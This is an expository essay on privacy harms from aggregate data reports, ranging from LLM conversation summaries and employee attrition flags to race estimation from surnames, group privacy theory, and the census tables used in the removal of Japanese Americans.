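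A private summary can also be false. Given the keywords "insulin" and "exam", a model might write about medical students when the users were diabetics worried about fainting during an exam. Noise can also let an empty group pass Urania's size check. Urania then picks random keywords for that group, so the summary can describe a topic that nobody raised.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a system that addresses both problems. It can cap each user's total contribution, however many conversations they have, and it counts only topics from a list chosen in advance. Software then rejects any summary that mentions a topic, figure or ranking that the released counts do not support. However, the system cannot discover topics outside that list.

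### Methods at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT also relied on fixed categories. As Annamalai and colleagues describe it, OpenAI first removed personal details automatically. Models then gave each conversation labels from five preset lists, the longest with 333 labels, and OpenAI published only results that combined at least 100 users. Preset labels carry much less risk than free text because they cannot repeat a name or a password. But a rare combination of labels could still single someone out, and an attacker could use fake accounts to bring a small group up to the 100-user minimum.

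Microsoft's study of health questions to its assistant Copilot was closer to Clio. Microsoft removed personal details automatically, had a model summarise the conversations, and used a model to group and name the results. Microsoft says the summaries did not reproduce users' words, but according to Annamalai and colleagues it does not explain how it enforced this. They found no mention of planted conversations in either company's privacy analysis. They did not attack either system, so their account shows where weaknesses might be but does not measure how often an attack would succeed.

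### Summaries of staff messages

Suppose the firm wants to give managers a written summary of what worries each department. Most of Anthropic's reasons for calling planted text impractical do not apply here. The firm analyses every message, and managers know everyone in the department and when each report is due. They also write to their staff all day, so they can add text to the data without creating fake accounts.

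It would be safer for the model to sort messages into fixed topics, such as workload, pay and management, and for the firm to report only the counts, as it could with survey comments. The topics need to include "no concern", or the model will assign a concern to messages that contain none. Managers wouldn't learn from the counts what is wrong with the workload, but they could ask their staff.

If the firm still wants free text, it should leave out messages written by the people who will read the summary. An analyst should also test the system on a copy of the data with invented secrets added, such as names, phone numbers, an illness, or an unusual event. The analyst should look for paraphrases of these secrets in the summaries as well as exact matches. Before release, someone who knows the department but does not manage it should read every summary, because an outside reviewer or a model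 might miss a detail that points to one person, like the parental leave in the survey comment.

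## Working out what the report says about each member

Suppose the groups in the firm's report are large and mixed enough, the figures contain enough noise, and no summary repeats anything one person wrote, so the report leaks nothing. A manager who reads it will still think differently about the people in each team, because the report is meant to change what managers think.

The smoking study changed insurers' beliefs in the same way, so they could charge every smoker more, including those who weren't in the study. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, points out that the finding can also help a smoker, for example by persuading her to join a programme to quit.

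An insurer that raises a smoker's premiums combines a general finding about smokers with its knowledge that she smokes. Managers can do the same with a team's figure, because they know who is in the team.

### Predicting people who were never in the data

The insurer used a single correlation, while Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, tested what a reader could infer from several at once. He tried to predict facts such as a person's occupation from their education, sex and other traits, using two public datasets, one on 30,718 adults and one from a 1997 survey of 10,108 internet users.

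Cormode's model used only counts, such as the number of people in sales who had a degree, with enough noise added to make them differentially private. The noise was small compared with counts of hundreds or thousands. From the counts, the model estimated how common each trait was in each occupation. To guess someone's occupation, it took the share of people in each occupation, multiplied that by how common each of the person's traits was there, and picked the occupation with the highest result.

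Cormode kept some of the adults' records out of the counts and then predicted those people's occupations too. The model was about as accurate for them as for the people it had learned from. He also looked separately at the people for whom the model was more than 80% sure of its answer:

| Data | Fact predicted | Right if always guessing the most common answer | Share of people for whom the model was over 80% sure |
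|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Occupation (14 types) | 13% | about 1% |
| Adults | Marital status (7 types) | 45% | about 25% |
| Internet users | Occupation (5 types) | 23% | about 17% |
| Internet users | Household income (9 bands) | 18% | about 3% |

In some of these tests, up to 85% of the confident guesses were right. Adding more noise made the model less accurate only gradually.

Cormode points out that all of this is consistent with differential privacy, because the model would have been much the same without any one person's data, but he still calls it an attack. Anyone can apply the published results of a genetic study of thousands of people to one neighbour for free, even though nobody would pay for such a study just to learn about that neighbour. He doubts that better anonymisation could solve the problem, because the patterns that allow the guesses are often the reason for publishing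 the data.

### From a team's figure to a member's chances

A manager at the firm sees that the model flagged four of the ten people in a team. How likely is any one of them to leave? Across the firm, about 47% of flagged people will leave, and so will 2.4% of the people without a flag (4 of 166). If flags are as reliable in this team as in the whole firm, the chance for a member picked at random is:

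0.4 × 47% + 0.6 × 2.4% ≈ 20%

Before reading the report, the manager would have put a member's chance of leaving at 10%, the rate for the firm. The report has doubled that estimate, but a manager who treated every member as a leaver would still be wrong about four people in five. The same calculation gives 2.4% for a team with no flags and 47% for a team in which everyone is flagged, so even when the report gives a result of 100%, a given member is still more likely to stay than to leave.

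These answers depend on what we assume about the model's reliability. The 20% figure is based on the assumption that a flag is equally likely to be right in every team. If instead the model catches the same share of leavers, and wrongly flags the same share of stayers, in every team, then the firm-wide correction applies here too. Subtracting ten points from this team's flag rate and dividing by 0.7 gives a leaving rate of 43%.

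Either assumption could be wrong. A support team that deals with angry customers may write gloomy messages all year, so the model might flag people there who like their jobs. The firm could check by counting how many of last year's flagged staff in each kind of team went on to leave. Even if the figure is 43%, most of the team would stay.

Carla joined the team last week, after the model's latest run. The manager may give her a 20% chance of leaving too, because she has the same boss and workload as everyone else. The model has never processed her messages, so this is purely a population inference. It is reasonable if something about the team caused the flags, but not if they were due to chance. If flags were random, one or two of the firm's 20 teams would have at least four flags, and Carla's chance of leaving would still be 10%.

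### Adding one more fact

Now the manager notices that Ana, who is on the same team, has updated her LinkedIn profile. Suppose 40% of people who are about to leave do this, compared with 10% of people who are staying. Leavers are then four times as likely to do it, so the odds that Ana is leaving rise from 1:4 (a 20% chance) to 1:1 (a 50% chance).

Without the report, the odds that Ana was leaving would have started at one to nine (10%), and the profile would have raised them to four to nine (31%). The manager would still have thought she was probably staying. With the report, the same profile makes her as likely to leave as to stay. This calculation assumes that the profile adds information the model's flags do not already reflect.

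Cormode retells an extreme example of Dwork's. Someone knows that the American broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but does not know how tall Lithuanian women are. That person can then work out Gross's height from a survey of Lithuanians, although she is not in it. Hardly anyone would know such an odd fact, but Cormode argues that a much more ordinary assumption also works, which is that someone resembles other people of the same age, sex and background.

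### Profiles that fit everyone and profiles that fit on average

The philosopher Anton Vedder distinguished two kinds of group profile. A distributive profile is true of every member, while a non-distributive profile is true of the group as a whole but not necessarily of each member.

Census figures provide examples of both. In some blocks, everybody has the same race and ethnicity, so the block's profile is true of each resident. A state's profile is usually non-distributive. Francis quotes an example from the Census Bureau, in which Alice knows only that Bob lived in Montana in 2010. The tables show that 89.4% of people there reported their race as white alone, so Alice can guess Bob's answer with high confidence. The Bureau deliberately allows such guesses. Her guess would be wrong for about one resident in ten, and she can't tell from the state figure whether Bob is one of them.

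The same figure can support one profile that is true of every member and another that is true of only some. If the model flagged all ten members of a team as about to leave, each of them was flagged, but fewer than half may actually be about to leave. Some averages describe nobody in the group. If five people on a team rate their job 1 out of 10 and five rate it 9, the average is 5, and a manager who plans for ten mildly dissatisfied people will misjudge all of them.

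A reader can also go wrong by comparing groups. Consider a company with two offices of 100 people each:

| | Remote staff who left | On-site staff who left | All staff who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| North office | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 100 |
| South office | 1 of 20 (5%) | 7 of 80 (9%) | 8 of 100 |

In both of the company's offices, on-site staff were more likely to leave than remote staff. Perhaps the few people on site in the north office had to cover for everyone else. The company's report doesn't show this pattern, because it gives only the share of each office's staff who work remotely and the share who left. The north office has four times the other office's share of remote workers and twice its share of leavers, so a director wrongly concludes that remote workers are more likely to leave. If the director orders remote staff back to the office, the company may lose people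 who had been content.

Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. It means assuming that a pattern across groups also holds for the individuals in them. Noise and minimum group sizes do not prevent it, because every figure in the director's report is correct. The company could prevent it here by publishing the breakdown within each office, if the smaller groups pass the checks for leaks.

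### When the guess is right and when it is wrong

Suppose the manager of the team with four flags spends none of this year's training budget on that team. If two members are leaving, the other eight lose their training because of a mistake, while those two lose it because of a correct guess about plans they may have told nobody at work.

Cormode notes that acting on a wrong belief about someone can harm them as much as acting on a correct one, for example when an insurer refuses cover. He adds that how sure a person needs to be depends on what they want to do. A blackmailer can make a few false accusations before finding a real victim, while the police may need much stronger grounds to get a warrant. A manager deciding on training does not need to be very sure, because a mistake mostly harms the employee, who may never find out about it.

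The report would therefore still be harmful if the model were more accurate. Managers would wrongly suspect fewer of the people who are staying, but they would be more confident in their suspicions about the people who are leaving.

### Guessing race from surnames and census tables

Guesses from public group figures can be very accurate. American researchers often need to know people's race when nobody has recorded it, and many of them estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) describes the steps:

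1. Look up the surname in a census list that gives the share of people with that name in each racial or ethnic group.
2. Use census tables to work out what share of each group's national population lives in the person's neighbourhood.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each group, then divide each result by the sum of the results so that they add up to 100%.

For example, a person might have a surname whose holders are 70% white and 30% Black. Judging by the surname alone, they are probably white. But they live in a neighbourhood that is home to five in every million white Americans and 35 in every million Black Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 for white and 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 for Black, so the chance that the person is Black is 10.5 out of 14, or 75%.

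The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true. For instance, families with Vietnamese surnames and families with Indian surnames both count as Asian but may live in different parts of a city. The surname list also covers only 90% of the population, according to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023), because it leaves out names that occur 100 times or fewer. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) adds that the missing names include many minority surnames, and that the census often undercounts minorities.

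Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, measured how much the census tables help. They predicted the race of voters in North Carolina, where voters had stated their own race on registering. The tables were a version of the 2010 census with noise from the Census Bureau's new differentially private system. The share of wrong predictions fell sharply once they added the tables:

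| Names used | Wrong with names only | Wrong with names and noisy census tables |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | 40.9% | 15.5% |
| First name and surname | 27.5% | 12.4% |
| First name, middle name and surname | 19.0% | 10.2% |

The effect varied by race. When full names were used, adding the tables changed the estimated probability of a voter's true race by an average factor of about two for white voters and 14 for Asian voters.

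*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a reply to an earlier paper by Kenny and colleagues, argues that a prediction of someone's race is not about the individual, since it changes if she moves across the country or changes her name. Kenny and colleagues accept that such predictions do not violate differential privacy, but answer that the public may still object when published tables let strangers guess someone's race much more accurately than before.

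The method's defenders compare the tables with and without one person's census form and find almost no difference, while Kenny and colleagues compare publishing the tables with not publishing them and find a large one. Somebody who has to approve a report is deciding whether to publish, so they need the second comparison. They should also ask what readers could learn elsewhere, since six southern states already publish the race that about 40 million voters gave when they registered.

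The same method can expose discrimination. US taxpayers do not report their race on their returns, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not use race to choose whom to audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They estimated race from first names, surnames and small census areas, and checked their estimates against North Carolina's voter records, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*.

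The estimates were often uncertain for individual taxpayers, but the team needed only the audit rates for two large groups. The team reported a range because the estimates were imperfect, and even the low end showed a serious disparity. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of political representation in Los Angeles, used a similar method because California does not record voters' race.

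A lender could use the same estimates to turn away Black applicants without asking about race. The lender would be acting on the estimate for each applicant, whereas the tax researchers did not have to treat any taxpayer differently because of an estimate. An organisation that only wants to check itself for discrimination can calculate the group rates and then delete the individual estimates.

### Separating leaks from population inferences

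An attacker's correct guess about a hidden fact does not by itself show whether the person's data leaked. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares two ways of making such guesses. In attribute inference, the attacker uses a model trained on the person's data. In imputation, the attacker estimates the missing fact from general patterns, as survey researchers do when someone skips a question.

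They tested attacks and imputation on census data and Texas hospital records. The earlier published attacks revealed no more than imputation did. In three of four tests, two of those attacks did worse than always guessing the most common answer.

Jayaraman and Evans then built a stronger attack that examined the inside of the model. They asked each attacker to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic, and counted how many of the picks were right. They also varied how many records of similar people the attacker had to start with:

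| What the attacker used | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only (imputation) | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Records and the model's answers | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Records and the inside of the model | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker who had 5,000 records already knew the general patterns and gained almost nothing from the model, but for an attacker who had 50, seeing inside the model doubled the share of correct picks. The attacker gained mainly by learning about patients in general, and training the model with differential privacy did not prevent this. Jayaraman and Evans agree with Cormode that this is a privacy risk, even for people whose records were not in the training data.

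The firm's analyst can separate the two effects in the same way, by comparing three guesses about Ana. For this comparison, we ignore her LinkedIn profile and assume that one of the team's four flags was hers.

| What the manager has read | Estimated chance that Ana will leave |
|---|---|
| No report | 10% |
| A report on her nine colleagues, with three flags | 17% |
| The real report on all ten, with four flags | 20% |

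The first seven points of the increase are a population inference, and the last three come from Ana's own data. This split assumes that Ana resembles her colleagues. If the team's flags were due to chance, we could infer nothing about her from her colleagues' figure, and all ten points would come from her own data.

Specialists mostly count only the last step as disclosure. For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked 13 privacy experts how to measure whether artificial records expose the real people behind them. All 13 agreed that it makes sense to compare guesses about people in the data with guesses about people outside it. Eleven agreed with a statement that a sensitive fact can be disclosed in this sense only about people in the data, and that penalising accurate predictions about anyone else "requires a broader ethical framework".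 One was neutral and one disagreed.

Pilgram and colleagues chose the panel for its technical expertise and included no patients' representatives or members of ethics committees. The vote is good evidence of how specialists define a leak, but not of what the people described in a report would accept. Pilgram and colleagues also acknowledge that releasing data can harm people who are not in it, and say that privacy metrics cannot measure this harm.

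Twelve of the 13 experts also agreed that the gap between the two guesses is not enough without the accuracy of the guess about people in the data. A test that reported only the gap would give three points for Ana, but her manager would act on the full 20%. The analyst should therefore give whoever approves the report all three estimates.

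## Deciding who is wronged when nobody is identified

Carla joined her team after the model's latest run, so the report contains nothing about her. If the manager reads it and spends the training budget on another team, Carla loses her training because of what the model inferred about her colleagues. She has reason to complain, but is her complaint about privacy? And does the team have a complaint of its own?

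Who holds a privacy claim affects who can object to a report, and when. If people have claims only over their own data, nobody can object on privacy grounds to a report that reveals no individual's data. If people also have claims as members of a group, or if the group itself has one, they may be able to object before release. The last two ethical views are known as "group privacy".

### A government that studies shopping

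*Limiting Access to Certain Anonymous Information* (Asgarinia, 2024) describes a hypothetical case that helps to compare the answers. Researchers have more than 60,000 records of people's purchases, demographic details and self-reported sexual orientation. They remove the names and use software to group people who buy similar things. In one group, 88% of the members appear to be gay. The researchers extend this finding to everyone in the country who shops that way. A government hostile to gay people learns of this and denies education and jobs to people with that shopping pattern.

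Suppose 1,000 people outside the study shop this way. If the pattern holds, 880 of them are gay and 120 are not, and the policy harms all 1,000. Nobody has linked a record to a person. The result also passes the leave-one-out test, because in a large group, removing any one person's record would hardly change the 88%.

Everyone in this debate would condemn the policy. They disagree about whether anyone had a privacy claim, and about when the wrong began:

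| Who has a claim | What they can claim | When the wrong begins |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 shoppers, but not a privacy claim | Fair treatment | When the government adopts the policy |
| Each of the 1,000 shoppers, as a member of the group | Protection from harmful inferences | When somebody publishes the inference or applies it to them |
| The group of shoppers | Limits on what others learn about it | When the government gets the result |
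| Everyone the data could affect, together | A say in how others use the data | When the study goes ahead without their having a say |

An official has to check a person's purchases before refusing them a job. Asgarinia leaves this step out to concentrate on the group. But the government could also harm the shoppers without checking any individual's purchases, for example by closing the shops they use.

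### Secrets within a group and inferences about it

The phrase "group privacy" covers two things. One is the privacy of secrets that members share, such as what four friends on a trip to Las Vegas may tell each other and expect nobody at home to hear. The American legal scholar Edward Bloustein defended this kind of privacy in the 1970s. He argued that people need to confide in each other to form friendships and make plans, and he treated the right to do so as belonging to the individuals who come together.

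The other is an inference that outsiders draw about people who have something in common. The shoppers have not confided in anyone, and most of them have never met.

A firm that analyses messages can intrude on both kinds of privacy. Suppose ten team members use a private channel to plan their move to a competitor, and their manager learns of the plan from the analysis. The leave-one-out test misses this kind of shared secret, but the ten had told only each other, and they could reasonably say that the firm has invaded their privacy as a team. The shopping case is harder because the people in it have no shared secret and no bond.

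### Why some researchers see no privacy violation

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes a person's own secrets from secrets about that person. On this view, as in the leave-one-out test, a disclosure violates someone's privacy only if it depends on that person's own data, so publishing the 88% violates nobody's privacy. The government's policy is a serious wrong, but the wrong is discrimination, which begins when the government acts.

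On this view, the government is to blame, which seems fair if the researchers could not have foreseen the policy. The view also explains why the same finding can be harmless elsewhere. For example, a health service in a tolerant country could use the finding to decide where to advertise a vaccine that gay men are more likely to need.

However, the view gives researchers no privacy reason to withhold the result, even if they know that the government is waiting for it. They would need some other reason, and technical specialists mostly leave such reasons to others. When Pilgram and colleagues asked their panel about predictions for people outside a dataset, the comments contained no argument for counting them as disclosure. The paper does cite a legal analysis under which such predictions could count as privacy violations. According to that analysis, though, restricting them in the United States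 would probably raise a First Amendment problem, because an inference is a form of speech.

Some technical work now questions this division of labour. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) points out that differential privacy deliberately allows advertisers to learn about an audience. Real audience labels include "heavy buyers of pregnancy tests" and "strugglers and strivers – credit reliant", and the people in these audiences may not know that the audiences exist. An advertiser can harm them with what it learns even if it cannot link any fact to a particular person. If it built the audience from its own mailing list, it also knows who the members are.

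*The ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) argues that tools such as differential privacy should have to meet a broader standard than confidentiality, one that includes harm to groups. It warns that organisations can use these tools for "privacy-washing", or making surveillance look acceptable. An employer that analyses every message but advertises that it reports only on teams could be doing this.

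### Claims that belong to each member

Vedder, who distinguished the two kinds of group profile, argued in 1999 that anonymous information about a group can still raise a privacy problem, which he called "categorial privacy". It arises when somebody attaches information from people's private lives to a group instead of to named individuals, and disclosing it can harm the group's members much as it would harm a named person.

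On this view, privacy matters because of what others can do with information. If a government bars you from university because of a fact about people who shop like you, it hardly helps that your name was not in the file. In Asgarinia's case, all 1,000 shoppers have a privacy claim as soon as the result is out, including the 120 who are not gay and about whom the government has learned nothing true.

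Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive Privacy*, focuses on the prediction itself. Somebody violates a person's predictive privacy by using many other people's data to predict personal information about that person, without the person's knowledge or against their will. An official who looks up a job applicant's purchases and concludes that she is gay has done this. Mühlhoff also wants the law to regulate "prediction power", the advantage companies gain over society from being able to make such predictions.

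This definition shows why consent from the people in the study is not enough. Even if all of them agreed to report their orientation, the government could use their answers to predict the orientation of strangers who never agreed. Asking those strangers for consent would not be easy. Asgarinia (2023), in *Big Data as Tracking Technology and Problems of the Group*, notes that analysts may not foresee what they will infer when they collect the data, and that people cannot choose which groups an algorithm puts them in.

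The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". It would apply to risky inferences, such as those that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision
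- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable

The person concerned could then challenge the inference. The government might pass the accuracy test with its 88%, but it could not justify using groceries to judge someone's sexuality, or sexuality to judge a job application. The firm would also struggle to justify letting managers use its flags to decide who gets training, because employees did not write their messages for that purpose and more than half of the flags are wrong.

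A right of this kind can't be absolute. If it were, smokers could have vetoed the research that linked smoking to cancer. You would also wrong a colleague by noticing their empty desk and guessing that they had lost their job, although nobody can help making such guesses. Any workable right has to specify which inferences or uses are unacceptable, and people will disagree about which ones are. A right to challenge inferences about oneself is also of little use to the shoppers if the government closes their shops without drawing a conclusion about any individual shopper.

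### Claims that belong to the group

Floridi (2014), in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, compares most people to sardines. A fishing net is meant to catch the whole shoal rather than any one sardine, so saving the sardine requires protecting the shoal.

In later work, Floridi argued that a group's privacy can be more than the sum of its members' privacy, just as a pile of books can be too heavy to carry although each book is light. Anonymisation can protect every shopper in the study and still let the government target shoppers as a group. He concludes that the group as a whole should have a right to privacy. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) describes this change as a move from "their" privacy to "its" privacy. It also covers groups created by algorithms, whose members may not know they belong.

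The pile of books example shows that a group can have a property its members lack, but not that it can have rights. Asgarinia agrees with Floridi that the government's access to the result harms the group's privacy, but denies that the shoppers have a group right. Her 2023 chapter was more favourable to such rights.

Her argument starts from a common theory that someone has a right if their interest is important enough to put others under a duty. The interest behind a group right could belong to the members jointly or to the group as a single body.

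Speakers of a minority language have a joint interest, as members of that group, in being able to use it. Asgarinia argues that people can have such an interest only if they know they are members. The shoppers don't know they are members of their group. Each has a strong interest in keeping their job, but has it as an individual.

A trade union is a single body with interests of its own. It may want everyone in a workplace to join, even though a few members would negotiate better pay alone, and it remains the same union as people come and go. A cluster made by software becomes a different cluster if the analyst reruns the program next month and different people fall into it, so there is no lasting group to hold the right.

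Asgarinia also argues that group rights protect things that members can enjoy only together, or that no member can be excluded from. The researchers could encrypt their model to hide the group's pattern, but an attacker might still query it and learn something about one person, who would then lack the protection the others have. A reviewer objected that this shows a loss of individual privacy, not that anyone can be excluded from the group's privacy. Asgarinia replied that the attacker learns about the person by applying the group's characteristics to them. The reviewer's objection still seems good, since the harm falls on one person while the group's pattern stays secret.

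Her point about continuity is stronger, though Floridi's supporters have a partial answer. Floridi holds that analysts design groups by choosing which features to look at and why. A government that targets "people who buy these products" can therefore keep the same target for years while the people in it change. But the shoppers still have no way to act together until they find out about the policy and organise. They then become a more familiar kind of group, and it is much easier to see how such a group could hold a right.

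Most of these objections don't apply to the firm's teams. Ana and her colleagues know that they are a team, can agree on a complaint and can choose someone to make it. It is also still the same team after Carla joins. The objections do apply if the firm lets software form a group such as "people who write short messages and rarely work on Fridays".

In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, Anuj Puri defends rights that belong to the group rather than to its members, in *The group right to privacy in the age of AI*. One reason for such rights, given in Puri's earlier article *A Theory of Group Privacy*, is that targeting people through their groups can reduce their autonomy and their control over their social identity even while they remain anonymous. Zerilli replies in the same collection that he has nothing against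 group rights in principle, but doubts that their main advocates have made the case.

### Shared interests and duties to protect people

A group that cannot act for itself needs someone else to do so. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero argues that people have a collective interest in limiting invasive and discriminatory uses of data, and that institutions such as data protection authorities should defend that interest. An authority could assess the study and object on the shoppers' behalf, even if they did not know they were a group.

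The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that information about one person is valuable largely because it reveals something about others like them, so each decision to share data affects people who had no part in it. Giving individuals more control over their own data cannot solve this problem. In the shopping case, the people who reported their orientation made it possible to predict other people's, even if they did so freely. Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should decide which uses of data are legitimate. The same purchase records might be acceptable for planning clinics but not for screening job applicants.

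Institutions can consider harms that no individual would notice, but they can also fail the people they represent. In the worst case, which Asgarinia describes, the government is the threat. An authority that answers to that government would be unlikely to stop the study.

Asgarinia's own solution is a duty that applies whether or not anyone has a group right. She draws on the philosopher Robert Goodin's argument that we have special obligations to people who are particularly vulnerable to our choices. Under this duty, researchers who find the 88% pattern must ask whether anyone could use it to harm the shoppers in the society where they live. If so, they should restrict access, for example by encrypting the model and setting rules about who gets the key.

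This suits someone who has to approve a report, because the duty applies before release and they don't need to settle what kind of thing a group is. They still have to judge who is vulnerable, and people they overlook have no right to invoke. Encryption also doesn't protect the shoppers from whoever holds the key. If the government pays for the study and can demand the key, the researchers may have to refuse to do it.

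### Discrimination law, dissenting members and medical research

Anti-discrimination law already deals with some of the harm, which is one objection to all these proposals. In a country that bans discrimination over sexual orientation, the 880 gay shoppers would have a case, and the other 120 might too, because the government treated them as gay. But such laws mainly protect listed characteristics, whereas software can form a group from any combination of habits. An insurer could charge more to people who shop late at night and often replace their phones, and those habits are unlikely to be on any list.

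To use a right against discrimination, people also have to know that they have been treated worse, and a shopper who is turned down for a job sees only the rejection letter. A privacy right has the same weakness, since nobody can invoke it against an inference they have never heard of. If a government has written discrimination into its laws, neither right is likely to help once it has the result. The best chance to protect the shoppers comes earlier, when the researchers decide what to study and whom to tell.

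A group right might also let some members overrule others. Some gay people might want the researchers to publish the result because it would help them campaign for better health services, while others might fear exposure. A union can overrule a member because its members chose to join and can vote, but the shoppers didn't choose to join their group and have no vote in it. Supporters of group privacy can reply that the group's interest should be only one consideration, weighed against individual privacy and the benefits of the research. That is more reasonable than a veto, but someone still has to weigh these interests, and should hear from members on both sides.

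The most serious objection is that limits on group findings would hold back medical research. To reduce disease, a health service needs to know which groups fall ill and why. Asgarinia answers that there is no real conflict. She argues that public health aims at justice for disadvantaged people, so anyone who uses a finding to discriminate against them is no longer promoting public health.

This answer overlooks that researchers have to decide about access before they know how others will use a finding. A health service can use a map to decide where to build a clinic, but an insurer can use the same map to decide where to raise prices. It is more practical to give the health service the detailed map and everyone else a coarser one, although outside researchers will then find it harder to check the work.

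### What people themselves object to

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) asked people what harms they would expect from different uses of personal data. Participants expected harms such as stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation from the use of demographic details or personality traits, but they were much less inclined to see such data as private in themselves. Women, older people and non-white participants were more concerned overall, though the harms that worried them depended on the data and the setting.

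The shopping case fits this pattern. Many people would not call their groceries private but would object to losing a job over them. This gives some support to McSherry's view that the complaint is not really about secrecy. It also means an organisation cannot assume people will accept an analysis just because the data seem harmless. However, the study asked about uses of personal data, so it does not show how people would feel about a percentage reported for their team.

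The firm can ask its employees directly. It could show them a sample report and the decisions managers plan to base on it, since people may accept a figure when it is used to start a conversation about workload but reject it when it is used to guide training budgets. The firm should look separately at the answers from people in small or unpopular groups, because their views may be hard to see among the majority's. If software has formed the groups, the firm will first have to tell people which group they are in.

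## When group results are used to target places and populations

The hostile government in the shopping case could send officials to question people leaving the shops that the group uses. Keeping names out of the results would not prevent this, because an authority can learn from a group figure where to look and then find the people itself.

Suppose a council runs a model over benefit records and publishes only the estimated share of households in each neighbourhood that have been overpaid. The figure is 30% for Mill Lane, a neighbourhood of 500 households, and 5% for the whole town. If the model is right, inspectors who visit 100 homes in Mill Lane will find about 30 overpaid households. At the town's average rate, they would have to visit 600 homes to find as many. The other 70 households visited in Mill Lane were not overpaid, and are inspected because of where they live. A figure for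 500 households would still pass the earlier checks for leaks, and the inspectors learn names at the door without re-identifying any record.

### Census tables and the removal of Japanese Americans

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, nearly 113,000 people of Japanese ancestry lived in California, Oregon and Washington. Two-thirds of them were American citizens, according to the National Park Service's *Confinement and Ethnicity*. The 1940 census had recorded their race and where they lived. LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* describes how the bureau began compiling this information within days of the attack. In February 1942 President Roosevelt signed an order that let the army exclude anyone from areas it chose. The government eventually held about 120,000 people in camps.

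The law seemed to rule out any help from the Bureau. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer explain in *Discussion* (2006) that a 1929 act barred the Bureau from publishing anything that identified an individual and from showing individual forms to outsiders. The act also prohibited anyone from using the information "to the detriment of the person or persons" it described.

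The Bureau gave the military counts instead. By January 1942 it was releasing figures to military intelligence for census tracts, which are small districts. It then sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to help the army plan the removal. The army used counts of people of "Japanese race" for areas as small as a city block. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* quotes the War Department's report, which called the census the "most important single source of information" before the removal.

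The army could use these counts to work out how many people to expect in each district and how much transport and housing it would need. It did not need names for most of this. It put up notices ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry in a district to report, and most people did.

Names would have helped the army find people who did not report. If the tables showed 200 people in a district and only 190 came forward, the army would know that ten were missing but not who they were. The Bureau's director, J.C. Capt, told his advisers in January 1942 that if the authorities wanted the names of missing people, he would give them "further means of checking individuals". He pressed for a change in the law, and in late March Congress lifted the confidentiality rule for the duration of the war. Anderson and Seltzer first held Dedrick responsible for the Bureau's policy but later found that he was following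 Capt's instructions.

Researchers took much longer to establish whether the Bureau had also released individual records. In 2000 it apologised for sharing aggregate data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* (2007). Anderson and Seltzer wrote in 2006 that the question of individual records was still unresolved. The next year they produced documents showing that the Bureau had given the Secret Service names and addresses in August 1943. The Bureau answered that request in only seven days, and Seltzer told Scientific American for *Confirmed* that this speed suggested "a well-established path". But the names were of people in the Washington, D.C. area, and the army had already removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The tables undoubtedly guided that removal, but these documents do not show that individual census records did too.

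Most of the protections in earlier checks would have made little difference. A neighbourhood with 300 Japanese American residents easily exceeds any minimum group size, and noise that hid one person would barely change the total. Publishing counts only for larger areas would have helped more, since a county total doesn't show which streets to visit. The army could have found the best-known Japanese neighbourhoods without any tables, so the removal would probably have gone ahead anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

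Anderson and Seltzer propose the term "meso data" for tables like these, which cover areas small enough for someone to find and target a vulnerable group. They place meso data between national or regional totals and individual records. The definition depends on what a reader can do with a table, so no fixed number of people makes a table safe.

Even if the tables were accurate, the army drew a false inference from them by treating ancestry as a sign of disloyalty. Even J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, thought nobody had made the case for mass removal. No person of Japanese ancestry living in the United States was convicted of serious espionage or sabotage during the war. A federal commission later blamed the removal on "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

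### Tables of Arab ancestry for Homeland Security

In 2002 and 2003, the Census Bureau made tables of people of Arab ancestry for the US customs service, which joined the new Department of Homeland Security between the two tables. The privacy group EPIC obtained documents about the tables in 2004. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census* describes one table of cities with at least 1,000 residents of Arab ancestry. The other, more than a thousand pages long, divided people of Arab ancestry in each zip code into nine categories, such as Iraqi, Lebanese and Palestinian.

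A customs official said the figures would help choose languages for airport signs about declaring currency. Anderson and Seltzer call this "patently absurd". The zip codes where Lebanese American families have lived for generations are a poor guide to which languages arriving passengers can read. But no evidence has emerged that anyone used the tables to single people out, so the case shows a risk rather than a known harm.

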